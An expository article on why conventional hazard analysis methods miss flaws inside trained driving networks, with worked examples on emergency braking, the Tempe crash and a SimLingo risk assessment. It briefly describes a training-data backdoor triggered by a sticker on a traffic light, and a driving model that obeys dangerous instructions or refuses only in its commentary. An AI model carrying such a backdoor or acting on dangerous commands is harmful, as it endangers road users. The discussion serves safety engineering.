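# Finding hazards inside learning-based driving models that conventional hazard analysis misses

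## Driving models and the usual methods of hazard analysis

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle in place of a person. Engineers once wrote nearly all of that software by hand, but today the central part is often a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by running the network on recorded or simulated driving and adjusting them until the output improves.

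Hazard analysis, which is much older than learning-based driving models, is the practice of working out how a machine could hurt someone before it does. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a hazard as a state of the whole system that, in the worst surroundings, leads to a loss such as an injury. A car that follows the vehicle ahead too closely is in a hazardous state, whereas a leaking brake line is only a possible cause of one. They warn beginners against confusing hazards with their causes.

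Engineers developed most methods of hazard analysis for machines whose parts have known functions. Most parts of a trained network have no function assigned by an engineer, and what the network has learned can be flawed (an internal hazard) even when every part works as built. Whether the usual methods can find such a flaw depends on how driving models work and on what the methods require an analyst to do.

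### How a driving model is put together

The traditional design splits the driving task into modules. Perception software turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects. Prediction software estimates where the objects will go next, a planner picks a path among them, and a controller converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Each module has its own specification, and people can understand the information passed between modules, such as "pedestrian, 22 metres ahead, walking left". Engineers can therefore check each module separately. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) points out that the older hazard analysis methods rely on this separation.

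End-to-end driving models give up some or all of the separation between modules. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) divides them into modular and monolithic designs. A modular end-to-end model keeps named modules with explicit interfaces, but its developers train the modules jointly. They measure the error at the final output and pass corrections back through planning, prediction and perception (backpropagation). A monolithic model is a single network with no such interfaces. It takes in sensor data and outputs control commands, so the whole model is the planner.

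Kou and colleagues analyse a modular system for Level 3 highway driving. At Level 3, the car drives itself within set limits and a person takes over on request. The system has modules for perception, navigation, and combined prediction and planning.

A module's name in a jointly trained driving model may not accurately describe what the module does. In a hand-built system, a specification defines the job of the perception module. Joint training instead adjusts that module in whatever way helps the final output, so it may take on some of the planner's work or leave out an object that never mattered to the plan in the training data.

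### How a model learns to drive

In imitation learning, the network receives a recorded scene and outputs a path, which the training procedure compares with the path a human driver took. The goal is to find the weights θ that minimise the sum of ‖f_θ(o_i) − a_i‖² over all recorded moments i, where o_i is the sensor data, a_i the human's path and f_θ(o_i) the network's. The recording shows what the driver did but not why. The network's output also has no effect on the recorded scenes, so a network trained only this way is never exposed to the situations its own small errors would lead to. Tesla uses imitation learning in its driver-assistance software. With version 12, in early 2024, the company replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets with a single network trained on millions of video clips.

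Reinforcement learning uses trial and error instead of human examples. The model acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each step. Training searches for the policy (the rule that maps situations to actions) with the highest expected value of Σ γ^t r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. Developers have to encode everything they want, including safety, in the reward. Senczyszyn and colleagues recently applied this method, which works the same way for cars, to a simulated quadrotor that learned to carry a package through a forest and land. Training ran for 20 million time steps and used a single reward function for the whole trip.

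A trajectory-scoring planner scores a set of candidate paths on criteria such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress, then outputs the path with the best weighted total. Hydra-MDP, published in 2024 by researchers at NVIDIA and several universities, uses a fixed vocabulary of thousands of paths. It learns to score them partly from human driving and partly from a rule-based simulator, which can grade every candidate because it has the true positions of the other road users. Such a planner can fail because it scores paths wrongly or because none of its candidates is good. Developers also combine the three approaches, for instance by training a model with imitation first and then refining it with reinforcement learning.

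### Fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP on emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is a convenient case for comparing methods because it has one job, to brake when a collision is close, and much can go wrong with it. Sun, Li and Zio (2022) used it this way in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, as have others. Sharma, Flores and colleagues (2019), in *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA*, describe the function as a series of distances to the vehicle ahead. At the longest distance, the system warns. Closer in, the normal brakes slow the car. At the "collision imminent braking distance", the emergency system takes over and has to stop or slow the car before it reaches a fixed minimum safe distance. The other distances vary with speed, weather and road surface.

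In fault tree analysis, the analyst writes the accident at the top, here a collision with the vehicle ahead, and below it the events that could produce it. The controller may have sent no braking command, or the brakes may not have responded to one. Either is enough, so an OR gate joins them. The event below "no command" might be "no object detected". In a car with two sensors, this requires the camera and radar to fail together, so an AND gate joins those two failures. The analyst continues until the branches end in basic events.

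Analysts can then use the gates to calculate probabilities. If two independent failures have probabilities p and q, an AND gate gives pq and an OR gate gives 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which is close to p + q when both are small. Two sensors that each fail one time in ten thousand would fail together one time in a hundred million, provided they share nothing, such as a power supply, whose failure would disable both.

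Dai and Kantarci (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, built a fault tree for an autonomous vehicle with collision as the top event. They assigned failure rates to its components so that the total stayed within 100 FIT, or 100 failures per billion hours, and used a Bayesian network to update the probabilities as evidence came in. Software is hard to fit into this kind of budget. The German car industry association, VDA (2025), notes in its guide to risk analysis that software lacks the reliable failure probabilities available for hardware. VDA says this about event trees, which trace what follows from an initial fault, but a fault tree would be missing the same numbers.

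Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, starting with individual parts. VDA describes seven steps: plan the analysis, break the system into elements, assign functions to the elements, work out how each function can fail, rate the risk, reduce it, and document the result. For emergency braking, one element is the forward radar, and one of its functions is to report the distance to the vehicle ahead. The radar might report nothing, report late, or report too long a distance. If the reported distance is too long, the car brakes late or not at all. The team rates that failure for severity, how often it occurs, and how likely existing checks are to detect it. They then add a safeguard, such as a comparison with the camera's estimate, and rate the failure again.

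When applied to software, FMEA examines functions rather than individual lines of code. According to VDA, an FMEA covers the systems, processes and functions that the team knows about at the time, but not risks from undetected, unspecified or unmodelled states. *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds that FMEA works less well when several failures occur at once or share a cause.

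HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis) came out of the chemical industry in the early 1970s. A team from several disciplines combines an item, a parameter and a guide word, and considers what the result would mean. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve, its flow and the words "too much". It also notes that the standard list had no guide words for the tasks of an automated vehicle, so analysts have had to adapt it.

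ENSEMBLE's *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept* (2022), from a European project on truck convoys, uses guide words such as "no", "less", "unintended", "reverse" and "late". Applied to braking, these give no braking, too little braking, braking for no reason, acceleration instead of braking, and braking too late. Some adapted lists also cover functions within the software. Hawkins's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* cites guide words for planning that include "conflicting" and "physically not possible".

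The lists of malfunctions grow quickly. Hawkins describes an analysis of an automated lane-centring system in which the analysts applied seven guide words to each of 24 component functions and identified 113 hazardous malfunctions. A phrase like "unintended braking" does not specify a cause. A badly trained network could produce it as easily as a short circuit, so the analysts have to find the cause themselves.

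### Risk ratings under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It first appeared in 2011, with a second edition in 2018. Early in development it requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment, in which engineers combine each malfunction with the driving situations where it could occur and rate every combination on three scales. ENSEMBLE sets out the classes:

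| Class | Severity | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of drivers can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% can avoid harm |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90% can avoid harm |
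| 4 | (no such class) | Almost every drive | (no such class) |

A lookup table turns the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (mildest) to D (strictest). For classes 1 and up, the table is equivalent to adding the three class numbers, where a sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Lower sums get the label QM, for ordinary quality management. The level determines how strict the development of the function has to be. Engineers then write a safety goal for each hazardous event that has an ASIL. Analysts assume that the malfunction has happened and judge what follows, so the part's failure rate does not affect the rating.

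Sini and Violante (2020), in *A Simulation-Based Methodology for Aiding Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Hazard Analysis*, analyzed the hazards of emergency braking in a simulator. They switched the function off without warning, simulated a driver who never brakes, and ran twelve standard test situations. They rated severity by the difference in speed at impact, with 36 km/h or more counting as class 3, and controllability by the time to collision, with four seconds or more counting as class 1. They assumed the highest exposure throughout.

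In one test, a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h hit it after 8.9 seconds with a speed difference of 42 km/h. The scores for this test add up to 8 (3 + 4 + 1), which corresponds to ASIL B. Seven of the twelve tests were rated B, one A, three QM and one D. In the test rated D, the car was 12 metres behind another that braked hard, and the driver had one second to react. Sini and Violante excluded that result as foreseeable misuse, because the driver had chosen to follow so closely, and rated the safety goal B overall.

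They left out the opposite malfunction, braking for no reason. ENSEMBLE rated it for the last truck in a convoy travelling at 90 km/h, which suddenly slows at 3.5 m/s² with other traffic behind. The rating was ASIL B when the gap to the vehicle behind was a second or more, but ASIL A when it was shorter, because drivers follow that closely less often and exposure drops a class. The more dangerous situation got the lower rating because the scheme weighs risk across all driving rather than at the worst moment.

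The ratings also depend on who does the rating. Sini and Violante cite earlier work in which different groups of engineers classified the same safety goal differently and sometimes revised their own assessments. Their simulator is meant to reduce this variation, but it still leaves room for judgement, as their handling of the D rating shows.

### The steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) takes a different view of accidents. Leveson and Thomas treat safety as a control problem, in which parts can interact dangerously even when each meets its specification. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing-leg sensors produced a false signal as the legs unfolded, which was expected, but the software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

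Senczyszyn and colleagues divide the method into five steps. Leveson and Thomas use four, because they write safety requirements throughout the analysis rather than in a final step. Sharma and colleagues applied the method to emergency braking in a car with no driver to take over, and their work shows what each step produces.

1. Define the purpose. The analyst lists losses and the hazards that lead to them. Sharma and colleagues have three accidents: the vehicle hits something that can move, hits something that cannot, or injures its passengers without a collision. Their hazards include failing to keep the minimum safe distance and exposing passengers to excessive braking forces.
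2. Draw the control structure. This is a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. Here the emergency braking controller commands the brakes, the brakes act on the vehicle, and sensors report on the vehicle and its surroundings through a state estimator.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, the commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context.
4. Identify causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about, or how a safe command could go unexecuted.
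5. Derive safety requirements that rule those scenarios out or limit the damage.

The third step has a fixed scheme. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller does not give it when the situation calls for it. The car is already inside the collision imminent distance and no braking command comes.
- The controller gives it and thereby causes a hazard. It brakes hard on an empty road, or brakes in an emergency with too little force.
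- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order. Zhong and colleagues have the example of braking that starts prematurely and makes the vehicle unstable.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long. The obstacle has gone, the brakes stay on, and the car comes to a halt in traffic.

The analyst always has to state the context in which a command is dangerous, since nobody would build in a braking command that was dangerous all the time. Inverting that statement gives a constraint. For emergency braking, *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) requires the system to send a braking signal when the most important object ahead is approaching and the system detects an imminent collision. A system that fails to detect the collision does not violate the literal wording of this constraint, so correct detection needs its own requirement.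 The paper treats it as one of the lower-level requirements for designers to find.

A flaw in a trained network would have to come up in the fourth step. In one of Sharma and colleagues' scenarios, the system miscalculates the path of another road user, so the controller sends no command although the two paths are about to meet. They name a fault in image processing performance as a possible reason. They used a grid to search for causes methodically. For each of four blocks (sensors, controller, actuator and controlled process), they considered information that is missing, inadequate, incorrect or delayed, and for each of those, four reasons (spoofing, component failure, unmet electrical requirements and failed communication). The grid has no entry for wrong learning. The closest match is in their diagram of the control loop, which includes flaws in the creation of the control algorithm.

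Other analysts would carry out the STPA step of identifying causal factors differently. Hawkins calls it the most challenging part of STPA because it depends heavily on engineering knowledge and experience and has no systematic method. For the lane-centring system, it produced more than 1,000 causal factors. This figure can't be fairly compared with the 113 malfunctions from HAZOP, which are deviations rather than causes. Some researchers have since adapted STPA to learned models.

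Companies can use more than one method. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the robotaxi company Waymo lists fault trees, FMEA and STPA among the established techniques, and finds STPA important for complex systems. It also developed its own hazard analysis for the software that governs the car's behaviour, one of the cases where it wanted a method suited to its needs.

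### Malfunction and insufficient performance

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed sensor, a memory chip that corrupts a value, or a programming error that sends the wrong command. ISO 21448, published in 2022 after a preliminary version in 2019, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. These hazards can come from a specification that left out a case, sensors or algorithms that do not perform well enough, or foreseeable misuse by a person.

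Problems with emergency braking can fall under either standard. If the radar loses power, ISO 26262 applies. But the recognition network can also miss a pedestrian when all the hardware is working. Missing the pedestrian in one camera frame may do no harm, but if the network keeps missing them as the car approaches, the car does not brake. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard.

The second standard sorts driving situations by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. Sini and Violante explain that the aim is to have as few unknown and unsafe situations as possible, if only by making them known so that engineers can address them. Developers usually do this by searching driving scenarios for ones in which the car behaves badly.

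The boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is not sharp. ISO 26262 includes unintended behaviour, as well as outright failure, among the causes of a malfunction. A mistake in preparing training data resembles a programming error in its origin and insufficient performance in its effect on the road. Zhong and colleagues at the car maker BYD describe the combined use of the two standards as still exploratory. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, specifically addresses AI in road vehicles. For a driving model with every part intact, though, ISO 21448 is the natural fit. A search through scenarios can show that the car misses pedestrians at dusk without revealing what in the network causes this.

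## What counts as an internal hazard

Engineers have no settled name for the cause inside the network. Some researchers call it a hazard, although the standard STPA handbook tells analysts not to.

### Two uses of the word "hazard"

Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in worst-case surroundings, and they add that it must be something to prevent. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard because, although it could end in a loss, flying is what an aircraft is for. "The network ignores red lights" is not a hazard either, because it refers to a component. They exclude component-level causes because an analyst who starts from a list of them can easily overlook less obvious ones.

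Senczyszyn and colleagues follow this rule for their simulated delivery drone. They classify flying too close to an obstacle as a hazard, and later consider weaknesses in the learned policy as possible explanations.

By contrast, Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, define "AI hazards" as the underlying causes that stop an AI system from performing its intended function. In one of their examples, a network detects light-skinned pedestrians more reliably than dark-skinned ones. They call the uneven detection a risk. The AI hazard behind it could be biased training data, or a flaw in the model caused by a badly chosen training objective. Their list of hazards also includes poor design choices by developers. They start from the definition of a hazard in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a general standard on safety, as a "potential source of harm", which is broad enough for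 either usage.

Kou and colleagues use "hazard" both for flaws in a model or its development and for failures of the whole system. In their summary, the hazards they uncovered include badly designed training scenes, biases in sensor fusion and internal model flaws. But the six hazards they list for their highway system all concern the system as a whole, such as failing to keep the correct lane position. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which surveys 31 papers, refers to hazards from the development process but to "root causes" in a model's layers. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), writers on AI in general often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably.

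### A definition and its cost

An internal hazard is a flaw that meets three conditions:

1. It lies in a trained model, either in what the model has learned (its weights) or in how the model computes (its architecture).
2. In at least one situation that the vehicle could meet under its permitted operating conditions, the flaw puts the vehicle in a hazardous state, and the same model without the flaw would not.
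3. Nothing has broken. The hardware works, the software runs as its developers wrote it, and nobody has tampered with the model.

To state the second condition more exactly, let D be the set of situations the vehicle could meet, H the set of hazardous states, and s(f, x) the state the vehicle reaches when model f drives in situation x. A flaw in f meets the condition if some x in D gives s(f, x) ∈ H but s(f′, x) ∉ H, where f′ is f with only that flaw repaired. Engineers can rarely build f′, because retraining a network tends to change many things at once. Until someone has at least approximated f′, the claim that a particular flaw causes the hazardous state remains a hypothesis.

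This usage breaks the handbook's rule, because in STPA terms an internal hazard is a causal factor. A team that listed "relies on the car ahead" among its initial hazards would be making the mistake Leveson and Thomas warn about. It also could not rate the flaw's severity, since the same flaw can cause a mild problem in one situation and a fatal one in another. So an analyst who reports an internal hazard also has to say which vehicle-level hazard it can lead to. The word "flaw" would avoid the confusion, but it would also cover the many imperfections in a network that could never endanger anyone.

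The closest official term to "internal hazard" is "functional insufficiency". ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) describes a chain in which a triggering condition on the road activates a functional insufficiency, which leads to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle. An internal hazard is roughly a functional insufficiency in a learned component. Engineers can establish a functional insufficiency from the outside, for instance by showing that a detector misses too many pedestrians, but to identify an internal hazard they have to say what in the model is responsible.

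### Other reasons a car might run a red light

Suppose a car with a learned planner drives through a red light. An internal hazard is one possible explanation among several.

An internal hazard is present in every car that runs the same model. If a car fails to stop because its camera has failed or a faulty memory chip has altered some of the network's weights, the cause is a hardware fault, and another car with the same software and working hardware would stop. The altered weights are inside the model, but they count as a hardware fault because training did not produce them.

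A coding error is a mistake in the instructions that people wrote. For example, the software in the car might swap the red and green channels of the camera image before passing it to the network. A programmer can correct this without retraining. If the same error occurred in the software that prepared the training data, correcting the code would not be enough, because the network would already have learned from the wrong colours. The resulting flaw in the weights would be an internal hazard, and the coding error would be its origin. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, the category in ISO 26262 that includes programming errors. It treats them separately because ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that the intended function is safe.

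Low sun behind a traffic light is a triggering condition. It is outside the model, and a better model might cope with it. Some triggering conditions occur on almost every drive.

A backdoor is harder to separate. An attacker could tamper with the training data so that a small sticker on the traffic light makes the network drive on. The backdoor is in the weights and may work in the same way as an accidental flaw, although its origin is different. ISO covers attacks in a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. There is good reason to assess the two risks separately, because an attacker can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try and then produce it at will. For an accidental flaw, how often the trigger appears in ordinary traffic is a reasonable guide to the risk.

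Finally, the network may have produced one wrong output, perhaps because of noise in a single camera frame. An internal hazard is a lasting property of the model, not a single event like this. An error that recurs in similar scenes is evidence of an internal hazard, but a model can have one even if it has not yet produced a wrong output.

### Two planners with the same test results

In a thought experiment, planner A stops for red lights and for stopped cars in its lane, while planner B stops only for the stopped cars. The developers test both on recordings in which another car always reached the red light first.

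| Traffic light | Stopped car ahead | In the test scenes | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No | Yes | Goes | Goes |
| Green | Yes | Yes | Stops | Stops |
| Red | Yes | Yes | Stops | Stops |
| Red | No | No | Stops | Goes |

No test of outputs on these scenes can tell the planners apart. Any score is a function T of the outputs on scenes x₁ to xₙ, and since A(xᵢ) = B(xᵢ) for every scene, T has the same value for both planners, however many scenes of these kinds the developers add. Simulated driving cannot tell them apart either, as long as the drives stay within the first three rows. The same output moves both vehicles in the same way, so the planners meet the same next scene and produce the same output there.

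The planners differ in how they would respond to the fourth row, and in the weights that determine this response. Planner B drives into the junction against the signal when it is the first car at the line, or when the car ahead legally turns right on red and leaves the lane clear. This is a hazardous state whether or not another car is crossing.

Changing the scenes can reveal the difference, but only if the tester makes the right change. In the third scene, the tester has to remove the car and leave the light red. If the tester makes the light green instead, both planners still stop because the car is in the way. The tester can also look inside the networks, since their internal values can differ even where their outputs agree. However, finding the colour of the light in a planner's internal values would not show that the planner uses it, because a network can carry information that has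 no effect on its output.

Any decent test set includes a car waiting first at a red light, so ordinary testing would catch planner B. But the fourth row is easy to write only because the misleading cue is already in the table. With 20 such yes-or-no cues, there are 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million, and the cue a network has learned may not be on anyone's list.

Real planners are also unlikely to ignore a cue completely. Suppose a planner stops when 0.3R + 0.8C is greater than 0.5, where R is 1 for a red light, C is 1 for a stopped car ahead, and each is otherwise 0. It gives the same results as planner B in all four rows, because a red light adds only 0.3, which is too little on its own to make the planner stop. Researchers have measured causal confusion of this general kind in trained planners, and in one model they have linked features for a car ahead to the traffic-light score.

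### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the vehicle's data to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

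Uber's system gave each detected object a class, such as vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the system stopped using the positions recorded before the change. It treated any "other" object as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
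| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the test vehicle's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's lane |

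The sensors had picked her up more than five seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concerns about false alarms. The vehicle was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit her.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so the crash meets the condition that nothing had broken.

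It is less clear whether the flaw was in a trained model. The system kept changing the object's class and lost its tracking history with each change. The unstable classification may reflect something the perception software had learned, although the NTSB does not trace it that far. The loss of history followed from a design decision, which an engineer could have found by reading the design. An engineer could also have found another gap the NTSB identified in this way, which was that the system could not assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk. These two gaps are better described as insufficient specifications than as internal hazards. If a single network had learned to disregard an object's earlier positions whenever the object's appearance became ambiguous, the car could have behaved the same way, but there would have been no written rule to find.

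Uber later changed the system to keep an object's history when its classification changes. The company simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres, braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, and avoided the collision. Because the new software also classified her correctly, the simulation does not show how much keeping the history would have helped by itself.

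### A flaw that never meets its trigger

Before the crash, Uber's test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. The software presumably changed over that period, but a weakness can go a long time without causing a death. It is debatable whether such a weakness is a hazard in the meantime.

Those who call it a hazard can cite the worst-case clause in the handbook. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a chemical plant that releases toxic material on a day when the wind carries it away from people. The release is a hazard even though nobody is hurt. Planner B might likewise spend months behind other cars without an accident, but its developers can't control which car reaches a red light first.

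Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, discuss a similar problem in the safety of advanced general-purpose AI. They define a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm. They regard goal misspecification, where a system's objective differs from what its developers want, as a well-established hazard, but ask whether it becomes a hazardous event only above some amount of damage or number of deaths, and who would decide. By their definitions, planner B's flaw is a hazard as soon as training ends, and the hazardous event occurs when the car first reaches a red light.

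The opposing answer is that the chemical plant has already released something, whereas planner B is waiting behind another car and the vehicle is in a safe state. Under the handbook's definition, the hazard is driving into the junction against the signal, and the flaw is only a possible cause. If the manufacturer uses planner B only on motorways without traffic lights, that hazard cannot occur.

Whether a flaw is an internal hazard depends on what the vehicle could meet, not on what it has met so far. A flaw with a rare trigger is still an internal hazard, although the risk is smaller. If the trigger is impossible under the permitted operating conditions, the flaw is not an internal hazard. Analysts often cannot tell which case applies, particularly since, as Senczyszyn and colleagues point out, critical failures may occur in situations that training never explored. ISO uses "potential functional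 insufficiency" for a weakness whose ability to contribute to hazardous behaviour is not yet established. A flaw can also become an internal hazard without any change to the model's weights, as when a manufacturer extends a motorway planner that ignores red lights to city streets.

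## Why conventional analysis misses internal hazards, and how far the argument holds

Researchers who propose new methods of hazard analysis for learned driving models usually argue from four premises:

1. To apply the conventional methods, an analyst needs parts with specified functions.
2. A trained network has no such parts inside it, and nobody wrote its behaviour down as a specification.
3. Its flaws begin in data collection, design and training, but analysts usually model only the vehicle in operation.
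4. An analyst who stops at the boundary of the component can report a wrong output but not the reason for it.

The conclusion that conventional analysis misses internal hazards could mean that analysts never list a danger, such as the car running a red light, so nobody guards against it. It could also mean that they list the danger but cannot identify the flaw in the network behind it. The premises mostly support the claim about the flaw. They give much less reason to think that analysts overlook the danger itself.

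### A function for every part

Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* that traditional safety assessment, which relies on design documents or code, is a poor fit for components that learn their behaviour from data. Kou and colleagues add that fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP assume that accidents start with a failed component.

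An FMEA of ordinary software shows what an analyst would lose with a learned model. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) analysed a forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes if the driver does not react. One component estimates the probability of a collision. They listed a wrong estimate as its failure mode, a software defect as the cause, and functional testing and a code review as countermeasures. On five-point scales, they rated the failure 4 for severity, 4 for probability and 5 for detectability, giving a product of 80, the joint highest in the analysis.

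If a neural network made the estimate, an analyst could still write down the function and the failure mode. But a code review would cover only the program that runs the network, not the weights the estimate depends on. Functional tests would still help, but only in the situations they covered.

So the first premise is too strong. An analyst needs a function for the part under analysis, and the network as a whole has one. The difficulty is in analysing the network's parts. If the estimator were hand-written, the analyst could split it into routines for the other vehicle's speed, its position and the braking distance, and ask how each could go wrong. A network has no such routines. A modular end-to-end model does have named modules, but after joint training a module may not do what its name suggests.

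Developers can also write a specification for a network afterwards, which weakens the second premise. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, do this for perception software that decides whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. They work at the chip maker Qualcomm. Among other things, they require that:

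- at least 99% of its classifications are correct in normal day and night driving, with no more than one false classification in ten hours;
- its accuracy falls by less than 1% when the satellite position is off by up to five metres;
- its accuracy differs by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between wet and dry roads.

A tester can check all of these. They limit how often the software is wrong, but do little to limit where. Suppose 0.5% of the test cases are on ordinary roads that run beside a motorway, and the software gets every one of them wrong. It could still be right in 99.5% of the test cases. The limit of one error in ten hours is stricter, but it is also an average, and a driver who commutes on such a road would meet the error every day.

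The 2% limit is more useful because it would reveal a weakness confined to rural areas. However, it only works for groups that somebody has thought to separate. The requirement does not include roads beside motorways as a group, even though Abbaspour and colleagues' hazard analysis is about such a road. A specification written after training can therefore catch many flaws, but it does not cover cues that nobody suspected the network of using.

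### Flaws that begin before the car drives

The first half of the third premise is nearly true by definition. Developers fix a model's weights and architecture before they install it in a car (unless it keeps learning on the road), so whatever caused the flaw must have happened before installation.

The second half is about what analysts do, and the best evidence is the survey in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Its keyword search of titles and abstracts found 144 papers. Removing those that mentioned STPA only in passing left 59, and a closer reading left 31, published between 2015 and 2023. For each of these 31, the survey records the system, any change to the method, the results of the analysis and which process the analysts modelled.

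According to the survey's table, all 31 studies modelled the system in operation, and only two also modelled its development. Both were about autonomous vehicles and covered security as well as safety. One, from 2018, combined STPA with a modelling method called the six-step model. The other, from 2020, used a variant called STAMP S&S.

None of the 31 studies analysed the inside of a component. Analysts were willing to change the method, since 17 studies modified STPA or combined it with other techniques such as fault trees or statistical models. These changes added security, privacy or numerical estimates but left the learned component as a single box.

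The survey has some weaknesses as evidence. Its search terms included "Robotics & Autonomous Systems" as well as machine learning, and its 31 studies include ones on an automatic crane and a smart television. This matters because an analyst has little reason to look inside a component that does not learn. The count also stops in 2023, and the survey was partly meant to show a gap that its own extended method, DeepSTPA, would fill. Still, the result is so lopsided that a few disputed classifications would not change it.

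The two exceptions in the survey suggest that STPA can cover development. An analyst can treat the developers as controllers and their choice of training data as a control action, and some later work does so. The third premise is therefore a criticism of how STPA is commonly used, not of what it can cover.

It also conflates finding a flaw with finding where the flaw came from. A tester who knows nothing about a planner's training data can still discover that it ignores red lights by changing the scene. Developers need to know the flaw's origin when they want to repair the planner or avoid building the same flaw into the next one. Modelling the development process could also help analysts guess which flaws to test for. For instance, if nobody recorded cars waiting first in line at a red light, analysts have a good reason to test the planner in that situation.

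### A risk assessment of SimLingo

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images and text and outputs driving actions, often with an explanation in words. One such model, SimLingo, uses only a camera, drives in the CARLA simulator, and can follow a user's instructions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a hazard analysis and risk assessment of SimLingo, the type of assessment that ISO 26262 requires.

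They started with five functions. SimLingo should process the information from its camera properly, reach its destination, comment on the driving situation, align its "action space", and reject dangerous instructions. They then listed ways in which each function could fail and combined them with nine driving scenarios:

- being at an intersection
- changing lanes
- making a U-turn
- overtaking
- speeding up
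- keeping a constant speed
- slowing down
- stopping
- reversing

They described the effect of each combination, rated it on the usual three scales, and set safety goals for the highest-priority hazards.

Yu and colleagues were mainly concerned with dangerous instructions. For example, a user might tell the car to reverse, and the car might do so without properly checking what is behind it. A conventional assessment deals only with hazardous events, so a model that refused every instruction would pass, even though the car would never go anywhere. Yu and colleagues therefore extended the method with "safe events", in which the car should follow the instruction.

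This conventional method did identify a danger specific to a new type of learned model. It does not tell the developers why SimLingo would obey a dangerous instruction. There are several possibilities:

- The training data may have contained too few instructions that the model should refuse.
- The model may judge an instruction by its wording alone, so that it refuses "hit that car" but accepts "reverse" when a pedestrian is behind it.
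- It may refuse in its commentary while its driving output carries on regardless.

More examples of refusals might fix the first problem, but they would do little for the third if the driving output does not depend on the commentary. Yu and colleagues do not trace the failures to the training data, the architecture or the training objective. The function of processing camera information "properly" also does not specify what the model should take from the image.

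A risk assessment takes the malfunction as given and is meant to ignore its cause, so this should not be counted as a defect in the assessment. If the cause were considered, an engineer who was confident in the network could give a deadly malfunction a low rating because it seemed unlikely to occur.

Analysts search for causes later, with fault trees, FMEA or the causal scenarios of STPA. The fourth premise is therefore a criticism of these later steps. The survey supports that criticism, since none of the 31 studies looked for causes inside a component. One of them, Sharma and colleagues' analysis of emergency braking, uses a grid for finding causes that has no entry for wrong learning.

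### What ISO 21448 already covers

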